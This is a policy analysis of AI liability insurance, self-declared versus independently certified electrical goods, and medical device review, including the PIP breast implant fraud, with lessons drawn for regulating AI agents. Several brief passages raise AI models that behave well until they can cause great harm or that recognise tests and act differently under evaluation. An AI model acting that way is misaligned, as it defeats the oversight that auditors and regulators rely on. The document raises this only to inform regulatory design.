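- Every frontier developer could owe a share of a catastrophe that any one of them caused, much as American law charges all licensed nuclear reactors after an accident at one. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) expects that developers would then watch one another and might form a mutual insurer, as many large law firms have.
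- *Reinsuring AI* (2025) combines mandatory private insurance with an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for extreme ones.
- Developers could issue catastrophe bonds, which AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes. Investors put up the money in advance and earn regular payments, but can lose it if a defined catastrophe occurs.
- The government could be the insurer. Trout (2024) would charge developers a compulsory fee for each large training run, based on effective computing power. If computing power alone set the fee, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.

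Weil also argues that precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as better containment of models during tests, reduce catastrophic risk too. The argument is convincing for security, but weaker for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to cause great harm. Such a model would lead to no insurance claims before then, and its developer might even get a discount.

### Thin data and competition on price

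Insurers usually set premiums from records of past claims, and frontier AI has few. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites before there was a history of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. When insurers have little evidence, they can charge more, which rewards developers who make their models easier to examine.

The history of cyber insurance is less encouraging. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, that market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify customers' security. They could price the risk without doing much to reduce it. With AI, insurers often cannot see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its stated controls exist.

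Competition could make this worse. An insurer that demands six weeks of testing may lose a client to one that only sends a questionnaire. Weil expects careless insurers to lose money, and they probably would if claims were frequent. But if a loss is expected only once in 30 years, a manager could collect bonuses on underpriced policies for decades before anyone discovered the mistake. Capital requirements would help, as would barring developers from meeting the mandate through insurers they own.

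### What insurers sell and exclude

Insurers already cover some AI risks. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and that some cyber insurers now cover deepfake fraud and security failures caused by AI. But AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. Mosaic, another insurer, called the technology too much of a "black box".

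Insurance looks more promising for the AI agent that books the hospital's travel than for a frontier model. Wrong tickets are common enough to produce claims data within months, each one costs little, and the hospital knows when it has lost money. An insurer could learn which agents make the most mistakes and charge more to cover them. Insurance is less suited to the hiring agent. A nurse who never learns why she was rejected will not make a claim, so the insurer has no financial reason to find out whether the agent treated her fairly.

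## Does a maker's own declaration protect users? Evidence from electrical equipment and consumer goods

A company can sell an electric kettle in the European Union on its own declaration that it is safe. A hospital in Ohio that wants a kettle for its staff room generally has to buy one that an independent laboratory has certified. Both systems are decades old and deal with much the same hazards, mainly shocks, burns and fires. In 2008 the European Commission asked the United States to accept the European approach, and in the dispute that followed both sides had to present their evidence.

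### Two ways to approve a kettle

The EU's Low Voltage Directive dates from 1973 and covers most equipment that runs on 50 to 1,000 volts of alternating current. It leaves out some more hazardous equipment, such as radiology machines and anything for use in explosive atmospheres. Under the procedure in the European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014), the current version, the maker:

1. compiles a technical file with the design drawings, an analysis of the risks, the standards it applied and its test reports;
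2. controls its production so that every kettle matches the file;
3. signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on each kettle;
4. keeps the declaration and the file for ten years in case the authorities ask for them.

The CE mark on a kettle is the maker's own claim that the product meets EU requirements, though it looks like an official seal. Nobody outside the company has to see the technical file supporting that claim before the kettle goes on sale.

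Each EU country has at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products after they go on sale and can ban, recall or confiscate unsafe ones and impose penalties. Some authorities pick products at random, while others mostly follow up complaints and accidents, according to *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010) by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the American workplace safety regulator. Makers do not have to register with anyone, so an authority sometimes cannot find the company that made a faulty product. It can then hold the importer or the shop responsible.

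OSHA has always required outside approval for most electrical equipment in workplaces, and since 1988 it has run a program of Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories. A laboratory tests a prototype of a product and, if it passes, lets the maker use the laboratory's mark. The laboratory then inspects each factory, typically two to four times a year, to check that the products still match the prototype. OSHA audits every laboratory on site once a year.

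The laboratory may accept test results from a manufacturer it has found to be qualified instead of running every test itself. An earlier notice, OSHA's *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2008), counted 250 laboratories and manufacturers in Europe that supplied test results to the American laboratories. An American certificate can therefore depend on the maker's own measurements, but an outside laboratory judges whether they are good enough and keeps returning to the factory.

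### The Commission's request and OSHA's refusal

In 2005 OSHA had considered a similar request from an American trade association, which wanted it to accept manufacturers' declarations for information technology equipment. OSHA invited comments and found that neither side offered data it could check. In April 2007 it announced that it would take no action. That same month, President Bush and EU leaders signed a framework for removing trade barriers, and the Commission soon began pressing for declarations. It claimed that OSHA's rule cost European exporters €1.3 billion a year, but did not explain how it had reached that figure.

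The Commission argued that declarations were enough for low-risk electrical products. It said that accidents usually came from live wires and neglect, and that liability law, consumer law and enforcement gave makers good reason to comply. BusinessEurope, the European employers' confederation, supported the request in its *Response to the Request for Information* (2009). One of its members had paid up to €25,000 to have a new model of high-end television tested. Companies that do their own tests can also start them during design, which matters for goods that sell mainly in one season. BusinessEurope added that compulsory certification burdens honest companies and that "unwilling" ones evade whatever rules exist.

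OSHA asked the public 45 questions, received 74 comments, and refused the Commission's request in December 2010. By law, it could change its rule only if substantial evidence showed that declarations would give workers a high degree of protection. The Commission therefore needed good data, and OSHA did not have to prove that certificates worked better. Little data was available, so the burden of proof largely decided the outcome. OSHA added that it was not calling the European system deficient for the EU's own purposes.

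### What the injury figures could show

The ideal evidence would compare injuries from certified equipment with injuries from equipment that only the maker had approved. Commenters on both sides agreed that no such data existed in Europe or the United States. OSHA fell back on general figures for injuries that kept people off work in 2005:

| Cause of injury | US private sector, per 100,000 workers | EU, per 100,000 workers |
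|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment | 0.46 (510 injuries) | 0.87 (1,584 injuries) |
| All contact with electricity | 1.76 (1,960 injuries) | 3.01 (5,510 injuries) |

The European rates were nearly twice the American ones, even though OSHA used the estimate of the EU workforce most favourable to Europe, 183 million people. With the lowest estimate, 106 million, the European rate for equipment would have been about 1.5. The American figures also included injuries that kept people off work for exactly three days, which the European figures left out, so counting injuries the same way in both would have widened the gap.

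Even so, the comparison does not show that certificates prevented injuries. OSHA acknowledged that the two sets of figures came from different kinds of reporting and may have defined equipment injuries differently. European mains voltage is also roughly twice that of an ordinary American socket, which can make a shock worse regardless of who approved the appliance. OSHA concluded only that the figures were a reason for caution.

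The Commission's own figures had a similar weakness. It submitted records from selected hospitals in six countries, which listed 6,115 injuries involving electrical products, and estimated that at most 1,243 of them involved a product that broke the rules. The Commission wanted OSHA to view these as a share of all accidents in the hospital database, about 0.13%. OSHA replied that 1,243 injuries were a lot for a few hospitals over a few years. Neither number is much use without an estimate of how many such injuries the same hospitals would have seen under an American-style system.

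BusinessEurope also offered a graph in which deaths from electricity fell faster in Germany, where makers could use declarations, than in the United States. The graph sets both countries at 100% in 1960, so it shows how fast deaths fell but not which country was safer. It starts 13 years before the Low Voltage Directive, and its American line ends in 1989. OSHA objected that the graph gave neither the number of deaths nor their causes.

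The Commission said that a steam iron was the only electrical product to have caused a fatal accident in the EU in ten years, though it did not explain which records it had searched. An outside body had tested the iron, but the maker then changed it during production. The two sides drew opposite lessons from this. BusinessEurope took the case as proof that certification is no panacea, while OSHA took it as proof that someone has to inspect factories. Both points are fair, since certifying a prototype does not protect users if the maker later changes the product.

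### Unsafe lamps and extension cords

OSHA had better evidence on whether declarations keep unsafe products out of shops. In 2006, market surveillance authorities from 15 EU countries began a joint project that tested 226 portable lamps. Of these, 162 (72%) failed at least one technical requirement, and 74 had serious faults, which is about a third of all those tested and nearly half of those that failed. (OSHA's notice at one point gives "nearly half" as the share of all the lamps.) In a second project, authorities from 20 countries tested 210 extension cords. Only one in six complied fully, and about 58% were unsafe enough to justify a sales ban or recall.

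The authorities did not choose these products at random. They picked lamps partly because lamps were cheap to buy and had a bad record, and the project's report warned that its results did not give a reliable estimate for the whole market. OSHA replied that this did not matter, because significant numbers of unsafe products had reached the public. The reply is persuasive as a criticism of declarations, but no system stops every unsafe product, and OSHA had no comparable tests of certified American lamps. Its closest evidence was a review of American recalls, in which its staff found none that resulted from improper testing by a recognized laboratory.

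Testing companies supplied more alarming numbers. Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the best known of the American laboratories, said that 31% of appliances and 45% of lighting products failed when makers first submitted them. The Commission replied that makers often submit prototypes to find out what needs fixing, and that a company testing its own products would fix the same faults. UL estimated that at least 20% of the products it reviewed would have gone on sale with faults if it had not reviewed them. But UL, which makes its money from certification, did not explain its methods, and its figures are hard to reconcile. It put the initial failure rate for information technology equipment at about 50% in its comments on the 2005 request, but at 16% in 2008.

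### Powers, money and the example of cars

A system of declarations needs an authority that can act against makers, whereas OSHA regulates employers. OSHA can penalize a hospital for using an unsafe kettle, but it believed it had no power to recall the kettle, ban it or stop the factory from making more. Congress would have had to grant those powers.

Supporters of the request pointed out that American carmakers certify their own cars. OSHA rejected the comparison for two reasons. First, the road safety agency and the Justice Department have the powers that OSHA lacks, including a way to ask a court to stop sales. Second, a few large, well-known companies make most cars, and recalls are very expensive for them. Electrical products come from many companies, and some of these have less to lose because they are small, foreign and quick to leave the market. OSHA treated protective equipment such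 as helmets differently from electrical products because a user or inspector can usually see whether it complies.

Cost was another obstacle. OSHA estimated that checking products already on sale would cost it $360 million a year, compared with about $1 million for overseeing the laboratories. It based the larger figure on the Netherlands, which spent $20 million on market surveillance, or about $1.20 for each of its 16.5 million inhabitants, and applied that rate to the American population of 300 million. Using Finnish spending instead gave $180 million. OSHA called these estimates illustrative, and the $1 million excludes the fees that manufacturers pay the laboratories, which OSHA could not estimate. The figures therefore show that declarations would move costs from makers to the government, but not which system is cheaper overall.

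### Europe's own review

Nine years after OSHA's refusal, consultants reviewed the directive for the European Commission's *Interim evaluation of the Low Voltage Directive 2014/35/EU* (2019). They still could not firmly conclude how safe electrical products in the EU were, because member states collected too little data. Six of the nine national authorities that answered a question about deaths had no figures.

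The consultants relied heavily on opinion instead. Eight of 11 authorities thought the maker's internal control did at least something to guarantee safety. Yet eight of 12 thought the absence of notified bodies since the 2014 revision had harmed safety at least somewhat. The second result is odd, because under this directive notified bodies had never approved products before sale. They had only acted as referees when a maker disputed an authority's decision.

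The people consulted generally admired Finland's surveillance system, but about half of the products its authority tested had faults that could endanger users. The authority concentrates on products it already suspects, so the share among all products on sale is probably much lower. The European Commission's consultants found that the main weakness was enforcement. Budgets varied widely, customs officers often lacked training in product safety, and national authorities could not penalize companies outside the EU that sold directly to customers online.

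Manufacturers argued that involving notified bodies would raise costs without catching cheats. Some small companies, however, wanted the option of an outside assessment to help them because they lacked the expertise to do their own. People can easily overlook this role when they focus on catching dishonest makers.

### The EU's menu of assessments

The Low Voltage Directive uses the lightest of eight standard procedures, called modules, from which EU lawmakers choose when they write rules for a type of product:

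| Module | What the notified body does |
|---|---|
| A: internal production control | Nothing, in the basic form |
| B: type examination | Examines the design, usually with a specimen |
| C: conformity to type | Nothing, in the basic form. The maker ensures that production matches the design approved under B |
| D: production quality | Approves and audits the maker's quality system for production and testing |
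| E: product quality | Approves and audits the maker's quality system for final inspection and testing |
| F: product verification | Checks every product or a sample |
| G: unit verification | Checks the design and the finished product, one unit at a time |
| H: full quality assurance | Approves and audits the maker's quality system from design to final testing |

Module B covers only the design, so lawmakers combine it with one of the modules from C to F. OSHA's description of the list as running from the least to the most stringent is only roughly true. Under G, the notified body checks each unit, while under H, which comes later in the list, the maker may do all the testing within a quality system that the notified body audits.

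Regulators can decide by risk whether to accept a maker's own declaration. Under the EU's rules on protective equipment, a maker of gardening gloves may declare for itself that they comply (module A), but a maker of climbing harnesses, whose failure could kill someone, needs a type examination by an outside body and continuing outside checks on production.

Whether a maker may certify its own product can also depend on its use of standards. A toymaker that follows harmonised standards covering all of a toy's hazards may declare conformity itself, under module A. If the standards do not exist or the toymaker departs from them, the toy needs a type examination. The AI Act has a similar rule for biometric systems. When a standard specifies the test and the limit, a maker has less room to interpret the rules in its own favour.

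Some consumer groups want the Low Voltage Directive to distinguish between products too, and to require a type examination for the riskiest. The EU may revise the framework that contains all the modules. The European Commission (2026) consulted the public on changes until February 2026 and planned to propose a law in the third quarter. It has grouped this work with reviews of standard-setting and market surveillance under the name "European product act" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

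### Compulsory tests for children's products

In August 2008, two months before OSHA put its questions to the public, Congress moved in the opposite direction by requiring outside testing of children's products. Under the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, makers must certify that these products meet federal safety rules, based on tests by an accredited independent laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission accepts. The maker still issues the declaration but can no longer rely on its own tests alone.

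As an exception, the commission can accept a maker's own laboratory if it finds that the laboratory is "firewalled", meaning protected from undue influence by the company. Any attempt by the company to hide or influence results must be reported to the commission. A frontier developer's safety team could in principle work under a similar rule, although it would still depend on the developer for pay.

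The numbers of recalls and violations do not show how much outside testing helped, because the same Act also lowered the permitted amount of lead in children's products and raised the penalties for selling unsafe goods. If fewer toys broke the lead limit afterwards, the cause could have been the testing or the threat of a larger fine. Recalls can also rise because inspectors are looking harder. A better test would compare random samples of toys from makers who had to use outside laboratories with samples from makers who did not, but when a rule covers the whole industry, there is no second group.

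Even the testing industry does not claim that laboratories alone can protect users. IFIA (2018), an international federation of testing and inspection companies, calls compulsory testing of children's products appropriate when the government combines it with penalties, well-funded surveillance and recalls.

### Comparing declared and certified goods

IFIA's own survey of small household appliances in 2014–16 is the most direct comparison of the two approaches. IFIA found safety-critical failures, meaning a high risk of fire or permanent injury, in 17% of self-declared appliances and fewer than 1% of certified ones.

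The TIC Council, IFIA's successor, ran another study in 2022. *Consumer Goods in the EU*, published by the British testing association BMTA, summarizes the results. *Product Compliance in Europe* (2023), published by the testing company Nemko, explains that the study looked at goods whose makers had declared them compliant without outside assessment.

The most useful check on the industry's figures comes from a British government regulator, the Office for Product Safety and Standards (2023). It bought popular goods in 15 categories, including kettles, phone chargers and dolls, and had a laboratory test them. Its report also cites tests by the consumer groups Which? and BEUC.

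| Tester | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IFIA (testing industry) | Small appliances in the EU and US, 2014–16 | Safety-critical failures in 17% of self-declared and under 1% of certified |
| TIC Council (testing industry) | 120 electrical goods from seven EU countries, 2022 | 85 did not comply (71%) |
| Office for Product Safety and Standards (regulator) | 700 popular goods in Britain, 2021–22 | 340 did not fully comply (49%); 81 had faults that could cause harm (12%) |
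| BEUC (consumer group) | 250 goods from online marketplaces, 2020 | 66% did not comply |
| Which? (consumer group) | 35 chargers, adapters and power banks of unknown brands | Three-quarters failed electrical safety tests |

The British results show that a high failure rate can overstate the danger to users. Nearly half of the goods fell short in some way, but most of those had problems, such as faulty labelling, that probably would not hurt anyone. The British regulator, which does not sell certificates, found potentially harmful faults in 12% of the goods, much closer to IFIA's 17% for self-declared appliances. The two studies covered different goods and may have defined a dangerous fault differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The regulator also cautions that its sample cannot represent the whole market. Shopping in person made little difference to safety, with 39 potentially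 harmful products from shops and 42 from online sellers.

The finding that fewer than 1% of certified goods fail dangerously has much weaker support. It comes from companies that sell certification. Most of the self-declared appliances in IFIA's data were on sale in Europe, while most of the certified ones were in the United States, so the gap in failure rates also reflects differences in sellers, technical standards and enforcement. Comparing goods within one country would remove those differences, but where certification is voluntary, careful makers may be more likely to choose it, and their products might have been safer anyway.

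Intertek (2023), another testing company, concluded from the TIC Council's work that non-compliant self-declared goods seem to be increasing in the EU. But two studies ten years apart are weak evidence of a trend.

Certification also needs enforcement, because a seller willing to break the law can ignore a testing rule as easily as it can sign a false declaration. BusinessEurope cites a European Commission review of 418 notifications about products that EU countries took off the market in 2005 under the Low Voltage Directive. About half of the products carried a third-party mark, which was often counterfeit. In Singapore, household appliances in 33 categories must pass safety tests before sale, but the product safety office (CPSO) still removed more than 6,900 unregistered appliances from online sale in 2024.

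### Which conditions hold for AI agents

IFIA wanted to add fully funded market surveillance to Carnahan and Phelps's conditions for relying on declarations (little harm, suitable penalties or a workable way to remove bad products). IFIA's members would benefit from stricter conditions, but Europe's experience with lamps supports this one, since an authority with the power to remove unsafe lamps can do little if it cannot afford to test them. The evidence from electrical equipment suggests a few more conditions, and AI agents meet some of them much better than others.

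A maker's declaration about a frontier model is easier to enforce than one about an agent product built on it. Like carmakers, the companies that train frontier models are few and well known, and a scandal could cost them far more than a fine. They also have the expertise to test their own models. The software firms that build agents on those models are more like lamp makers. There are many of them, they can be small or foreign, and a firm with 20 employees may have no testing specialist.

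Makers of electrical goods rarely depart from the standards, according to the European Commission's consultants, and authorities use the same standards to check the goods. An inspector who measures a leakage current above the limit can prove that the maker's declaration is false. An inspector would struggle to disprove a general declaration that an AI agent is aligned, so declarations make more sense for narrow promises, such as a spending limit for the AI travel agent.

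Once a lamp is on sale, an authority can buy one anonymously and be confident that it is the same product everyone else gets. The authority could also open an ordinary account with an AI travel agent and run hundreds of bookings without renting a laboratory. But an AI agent may recognize a test and behave differently, so authorities would also need evidence from real use, such as logs and complaints from a hospital that uses the agent.

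These checks would also need a budget. OSHA roughly estimated that policing workplace electrical products would cost $360 million, while the US government's AI testing center receives $10 million a year. The two jobs are different, but the comparison suggests how little public money is available to check whether developers' declarations are true.

A supplier that runs an AI agent on its own computers can withdraw a faulty version from every customer within minutes, while a recalled kettle may stay in a kitchen for years. This advantage disappears if people have downloaded the model, because nobody can recall their copies.

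Market surveillance protects people better when they can notice a harm and repair it, because it begins after a product is in use and its first warning may be an injury. A wrong plane ticket is a tolerable warning, since the hospital can usually get a new one. But the authority may get no warning about the hiring agent, for which the AI Act accepts the provider's own declaration, because rejected nurses seldom know they have grounds to complain.

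## Does independent review before sale protect patients? Evidence from medical devices

A woman with a faulty breast implant needs another operation to fix it. For products like this, a warning after the sale comes too late, so both the EU and the United States require independent review of the more dangerous medical devices before anyone can sell them. Notified bodies do this review in the EU, and a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), does it in the United States.

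### Matching the assessor to the device

EU law sorts devices into four classes, based mainly on how far a device enters the body, how long it stays there and whether it has its own power source.

| EU class | Example | Assessment before sale |
|---|---|---|
| I | Wheelchair | The maker declares conformity itself |
| IIa | Hearing aid | A notified body audits the quality system and examines a sample of the technical files |
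| IIb | Ventilator | The same, with a larger sample |
| III | Breast implant, heart valve | A notified body audits the quality system and examines the file for every device |

A few class I products, such as sterile dressings, need a notified body for one aspect only, in this case the sterilization.

The United States sorts medical devices into three classes. Makers can sell most class I devices without any review. For most class II devices, the maker must show, through a procedure called 510(k), that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not make the new device less safe or effective. The FDA then "clears" the device, usually without a clinical trial. Class III devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply scientific evidence, normally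 including trials in patients, that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective.

The 510(k) route saves a lot of work, but the predicate, the device a new product is compared with, may itself have been cleared because it resembled an older device. After several steps, a new product can differ substantially from anything doctors tested in a trial. Anthropic's alignment rating for Claude Opus 5 rested partly on a similar comparison with Fable 5. The inference is sensible for one step but gets weaker if each new model's rating relies on the previous model's.

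### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a company in the south of France, told its assessor that it filled its implants with an approved silicone gel made by NuSil. A criminal investigation later established that PIP had been using an unapproved gel since October 2002. The substitute was cheap and homemade, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*.

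PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. It first approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval three times. After the EU moved breast implants into class III, PIP also had to submit its design. According to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, PIP applied on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate 19 days later.

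#### What TÜV looked at

TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). Le Quotidien du Médecin counts 13 checks over a slightly longer period, none of which found a breach of the rules.

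PIP used the warnings to switch production to the approved silicone before each visit and hide every trace of the unapproved kind, as *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020) of the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's Federal Court of Justice, describes. It also deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from its computer records.

But PIP did not falsify its records of the approved gel. They showed that it bought none in 2004, though it made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years together. The French judges considered this an obvious anomaly that called for an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because employees hid the unapproved gel only after hearing that an audit was coming. TÜV could also have asked NuSil how much gel it had delivered.

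TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds because an auditor would have had to pick out the orders for one gel from a long list of raw materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for stocks and cancelled orders. It also said that the comparison made sense only if there was already a reason for suspicion, and that until 2007 PIP's implants had ruptured about as often as other makers' did. These arguments might excuse an auditor for missing a quarter with few gel purchases, but they are a weak excuse for missing a whole year with none, when PIP was making far more implants than before.

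The FDA refused in 2000 to let PIP sell implants in the United States, but nobody told TÜV, according to facts debated in the French case. Assessors of AI models could likewise approve a model without knowing that another assessor had rejected it, if confidential contracts stop them from warning one another.

#### The women affected

A government inspection uncovered the fraud. The French regulator visited the factory on 16 and 17 March 2010, after the implants had begun rupturing at an abnormal rate, and banned their sale two weeks later. By then PIP had sold nearly a million implants, and Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of victims at about 400,000, most of them in Latin America.

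In France, 30,000 women had the implants. By the end of 2012, 14,990 had had them removed and 5,048 had had at least one implant fail, according to the French regulator, ANSM (2013).

The medical harm is less clear than these figures suggest. SCENIHR's *Safety of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) Silicone Breast Implants (2013 update)* (2014), an opinion from an EU scientific committee, confirms that PIP implants ruptured far more often than other makes. But it found no reliable evidence that a ruptured PIP implant was more dangerous than any other ruptured implant, and no convincing reason to remove intact ones routinely. The French health ministry had already advised women to have them removed as a precaution. Some women probably had unnecessary surgery because, for years, nobody outside the company had known what was in the implants.

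#### What the courts decided

PIP's founder was sentenced to four years in prison, and the company went into liquidation. Patients sought compensation from the certifier, and courts in different countries ruled very differently on their claims.

Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, claimed €40,000 from TÜV. Her case reached the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled in 2017 that a notified body had to be alert and take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might break the rules. It had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records.

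German patients still lost their claims against TÜV Rheinland. In 2020 the Bundesgerichtshof held that they had no rights under TÜV's contract with PIP, though it left open a claim for breach of a law meant to protect them. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports that the last German claim failed, after more than 240 decisions in the company's favour, and that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also rejected claims. TÜV says it certified PIP's quality system, as the law required, and never tested the implants. French criminal courts recognized TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud.

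French civil courts issued conflicting rulings on TÜV's liability. A court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court cleared it in 2015, so hundreds of women had to repay their damages (Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015)). The Cour de cassation overturned that decision in 2018. In February 2021, in separate cases that had also begun in Toulon, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 who could not show that they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the court ordered TÜV to pay each plaintiff €3,000, or about €40 million in all.

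In May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had failed in its duty of vigilance. It sent the question of damages back to a lower court because the judges in Aix had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. In a separate case, 13 women won an average of €16,555 each (Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023)).

The French and EU judgments apply the same test, and much of their disagreement is about what TÜV's auditors had seen. The EU court ruled on the basis that the auditors never looked at the business records. The French judges found that the auditors had checked the purchasing department at audits from November 2004 onward, so the evidence was available to them.

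*Regulating certification bodies in the field of medical devices* argues that certifiers will do their duty only if injured patients can sue them. Nothing in the French judgment suggests that TÜV's failure was wilful, so PIP's patients would probably have lost in France too under the immunity that the FRONTIER Act would give verifiers of AI models.

The PIP case shows the risk of assessing AI developers from documents they supply. Comparing two sets of numbers would have exposed PIP, and the company had no reason to expect anyone to compare them. The closest equivalent for AI is Brundage and colleagues' proposal to compare a developer's total computing power with the amount its declared projects used. Testing AI may also be harder, because a model may detect that it is being tested, whereas PIP's staff could behave well for an audit only if they had heard about it.

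### What changed in 2017

Unannounced audits were so rare under the old rules that the European Commission had to explain how to arrange them in a recommendation after the scandal. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) of 2017, which replaced those rules and has applied since May 2021, made them compulsory. Its other changes for notified bodies also read like a list of what went wrong at PIP:

- The body must visit the maker without warning at least once every five years, and test a sample of devices or check that someone has.
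- For class III devices, it must test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought match the number of devices made.
- As a rule, the same lead auditor may not audit one maker for more than three years in a row.
- National and EU experts jointly assess each body before a country can designate it.
- For the riskiest implants, an independent panel of experts can give an opinion on the clinical evidence.

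PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so the regulation would have required at least one surprise visit during that time and would very likely have caught PIP. This is weaker evidence for the regulation than it seems, because lawmakers wrote it with PIP in mind and the next dishonest maker may cheat in some other way.

### Too few notified bodies

The stricter rules applied to assessors as well as makers, and many assessors did not qualify at first or did not try. When the Commission proposed postponing the deadlines in January 2023, it counted 36 bodies designated under the MDR. By October 2022, these bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. About 21,400 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire between January 2023 and May 2024.

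MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reported in a 2022 survey that a certificate typically took 13 to 18 months. More than half of the companies planned to cut their product range, by about a third. These were only plans, reported by companies that wanted relief, and some of the products may have been discontinued anyway. But the Commission took the risk of shortages seriously, and the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for the others. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices* notes that this was one of several extensions, all caused by bottlenecks at the notified bodies.

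The extensions kept useful devices in hospitals, but they also let devices stay on sale for years on certificates from the system that had failed to stop PIP. A legislature that requires outside assessment of AI before there are enough assessors may face the same choice between blocking products and waiving the check.

Slow certification would be a bigger problem for AI than it is for implants. At its recent pace, Anthropic would replace a model about five times in the 13 months it would take to get a certificate.

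### The revision proposed in 2025

On 16 December 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the regulation. Companies had complained of unpredictable timetables, disproportionate assessments and high costs, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Proposes Reform of the Medical Devices Regulation* (2025). The proposal would make several changes to the assessors' work:

- Certificates would no longer expire after five years. Notified bodies would instead review them periodically, depending on the risk (Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025)).
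- Some software, reusable surgical instruments and accessories to powered implants would move to lower classes. Devices that fell far enough would no longer need a notified body (Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025)).
- Notified bodies themselves would face stronger oversight, for which the European Parliament's summary foresees extra spending.
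- Medical devices that contain AI would leave the AI Act's high-risk category, as Medical Device Network explains, so device law would do most of the work.

Four days earlier the Commission had also published draft rules on how notified bodies should run their assessments, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026).

RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has kept most of the proposal, and the full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026 (Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026)). TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the association of TÜV companies, warns that the member states' separate position would create safety gaps by reducing the number of independent checks. The association's members sell those checks, but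 they also know better than most people what the checks find.

Longer-lasting certificates seem a reasonable way to free up assessors, provided the periodic reviews take place. But if certificates have no expiry date, makers are no longer required to prove their case again.

### Private reviewers at the FDA

The United States has tried to get some of the benefits of notified bodies while keeping the final decision with the government. Under a 1997 law, the FDA accredits private organizations to review 510(k) submissions for many low- and moderate-risk devices, but not for the most dangerous ones. The manufacturer chooses and pays the reviewer, which examines the submission by the FDA's criteria and sends the agency a recommendation. The FDA then aims to decide within 30 days.

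Device makers have sent only a few percent of their 510(k) submissions through this program. One reason is probably that it has often saved them little, because FDA staff did not trust the private reviews enough to rely on them and routinely repeated them. When the agency negotiated industry fees for the years from 2017, it promised to work towards ending routine re-review through better training and audits of the private reviewers.

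The re-reviews give some evidence about quality, but they show what the FDA's staff thought of the reviews, not whether the devices were less safe. They also bear on plans for licensed AI verifiers. A government that rechecks every private report needs nearly as many experts as it would need to do the work itself. If it checks none, a verifier may fail as TÜV did. Auditing a random sample would be a sensible compromise, but only if the government employs people who can recognize a bad report.

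### Do more European devices go wrong?

The best-known comparison of the two systems is by Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of rates of safety issues and reporting of trial outcomes for medical devices*. They searched public databases for later safety alerts and recalls affecting 309 new heart, bone and nerve devices approved in Europe between 2005 and 2010.

| Where the device was first approved | Devices | With a safety alert or recall |
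|---|---|---|
| European Union | 232 | 62 (27%) |
| United States | 77 | 11 (14%) |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between the devices, those approved first in the EU were 2.9 times as likely to have an alert or recall at any given time. The margin of error was wide, from 1.4 to 6.2.

The result fits the view that the FDA catches faults that notified bodies miss, but it could also reflect how companies choose where to apply first. They may take their more experimental devices to Europe because approval there is easier, and the adjustment can only partly correct for that. An alert also doesn't necessarily mean that a patient was injured, and a widely used device has more chances to trigger an alert.

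Other comparisons are weaker. In 2012 the FDA published 12 cases of unsafe or ineffective devices that the EU had approved and the United States had not. The agency picked the cases itself, and they don't show how many faulty devices it had allowed onto the market. A 2011 study by the Boston Consulting Group for Eucomed, then the European industry's association, found similar numbers of serious recalls in both places, but the number of recalls depends on how hard the authorities look for faults.

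Differences in risk between devices can mislead people even within one country. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year through 510(k), its lighter route, and gives full premarket approval to a few dozen. In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) found that 80 of 113 high-risk American recalls from 2005 to 2009 involved cleared devices and only 21 involved approved ones. Per device, the approved ones were probably recalled more often, since they can do the most harm when they fail.

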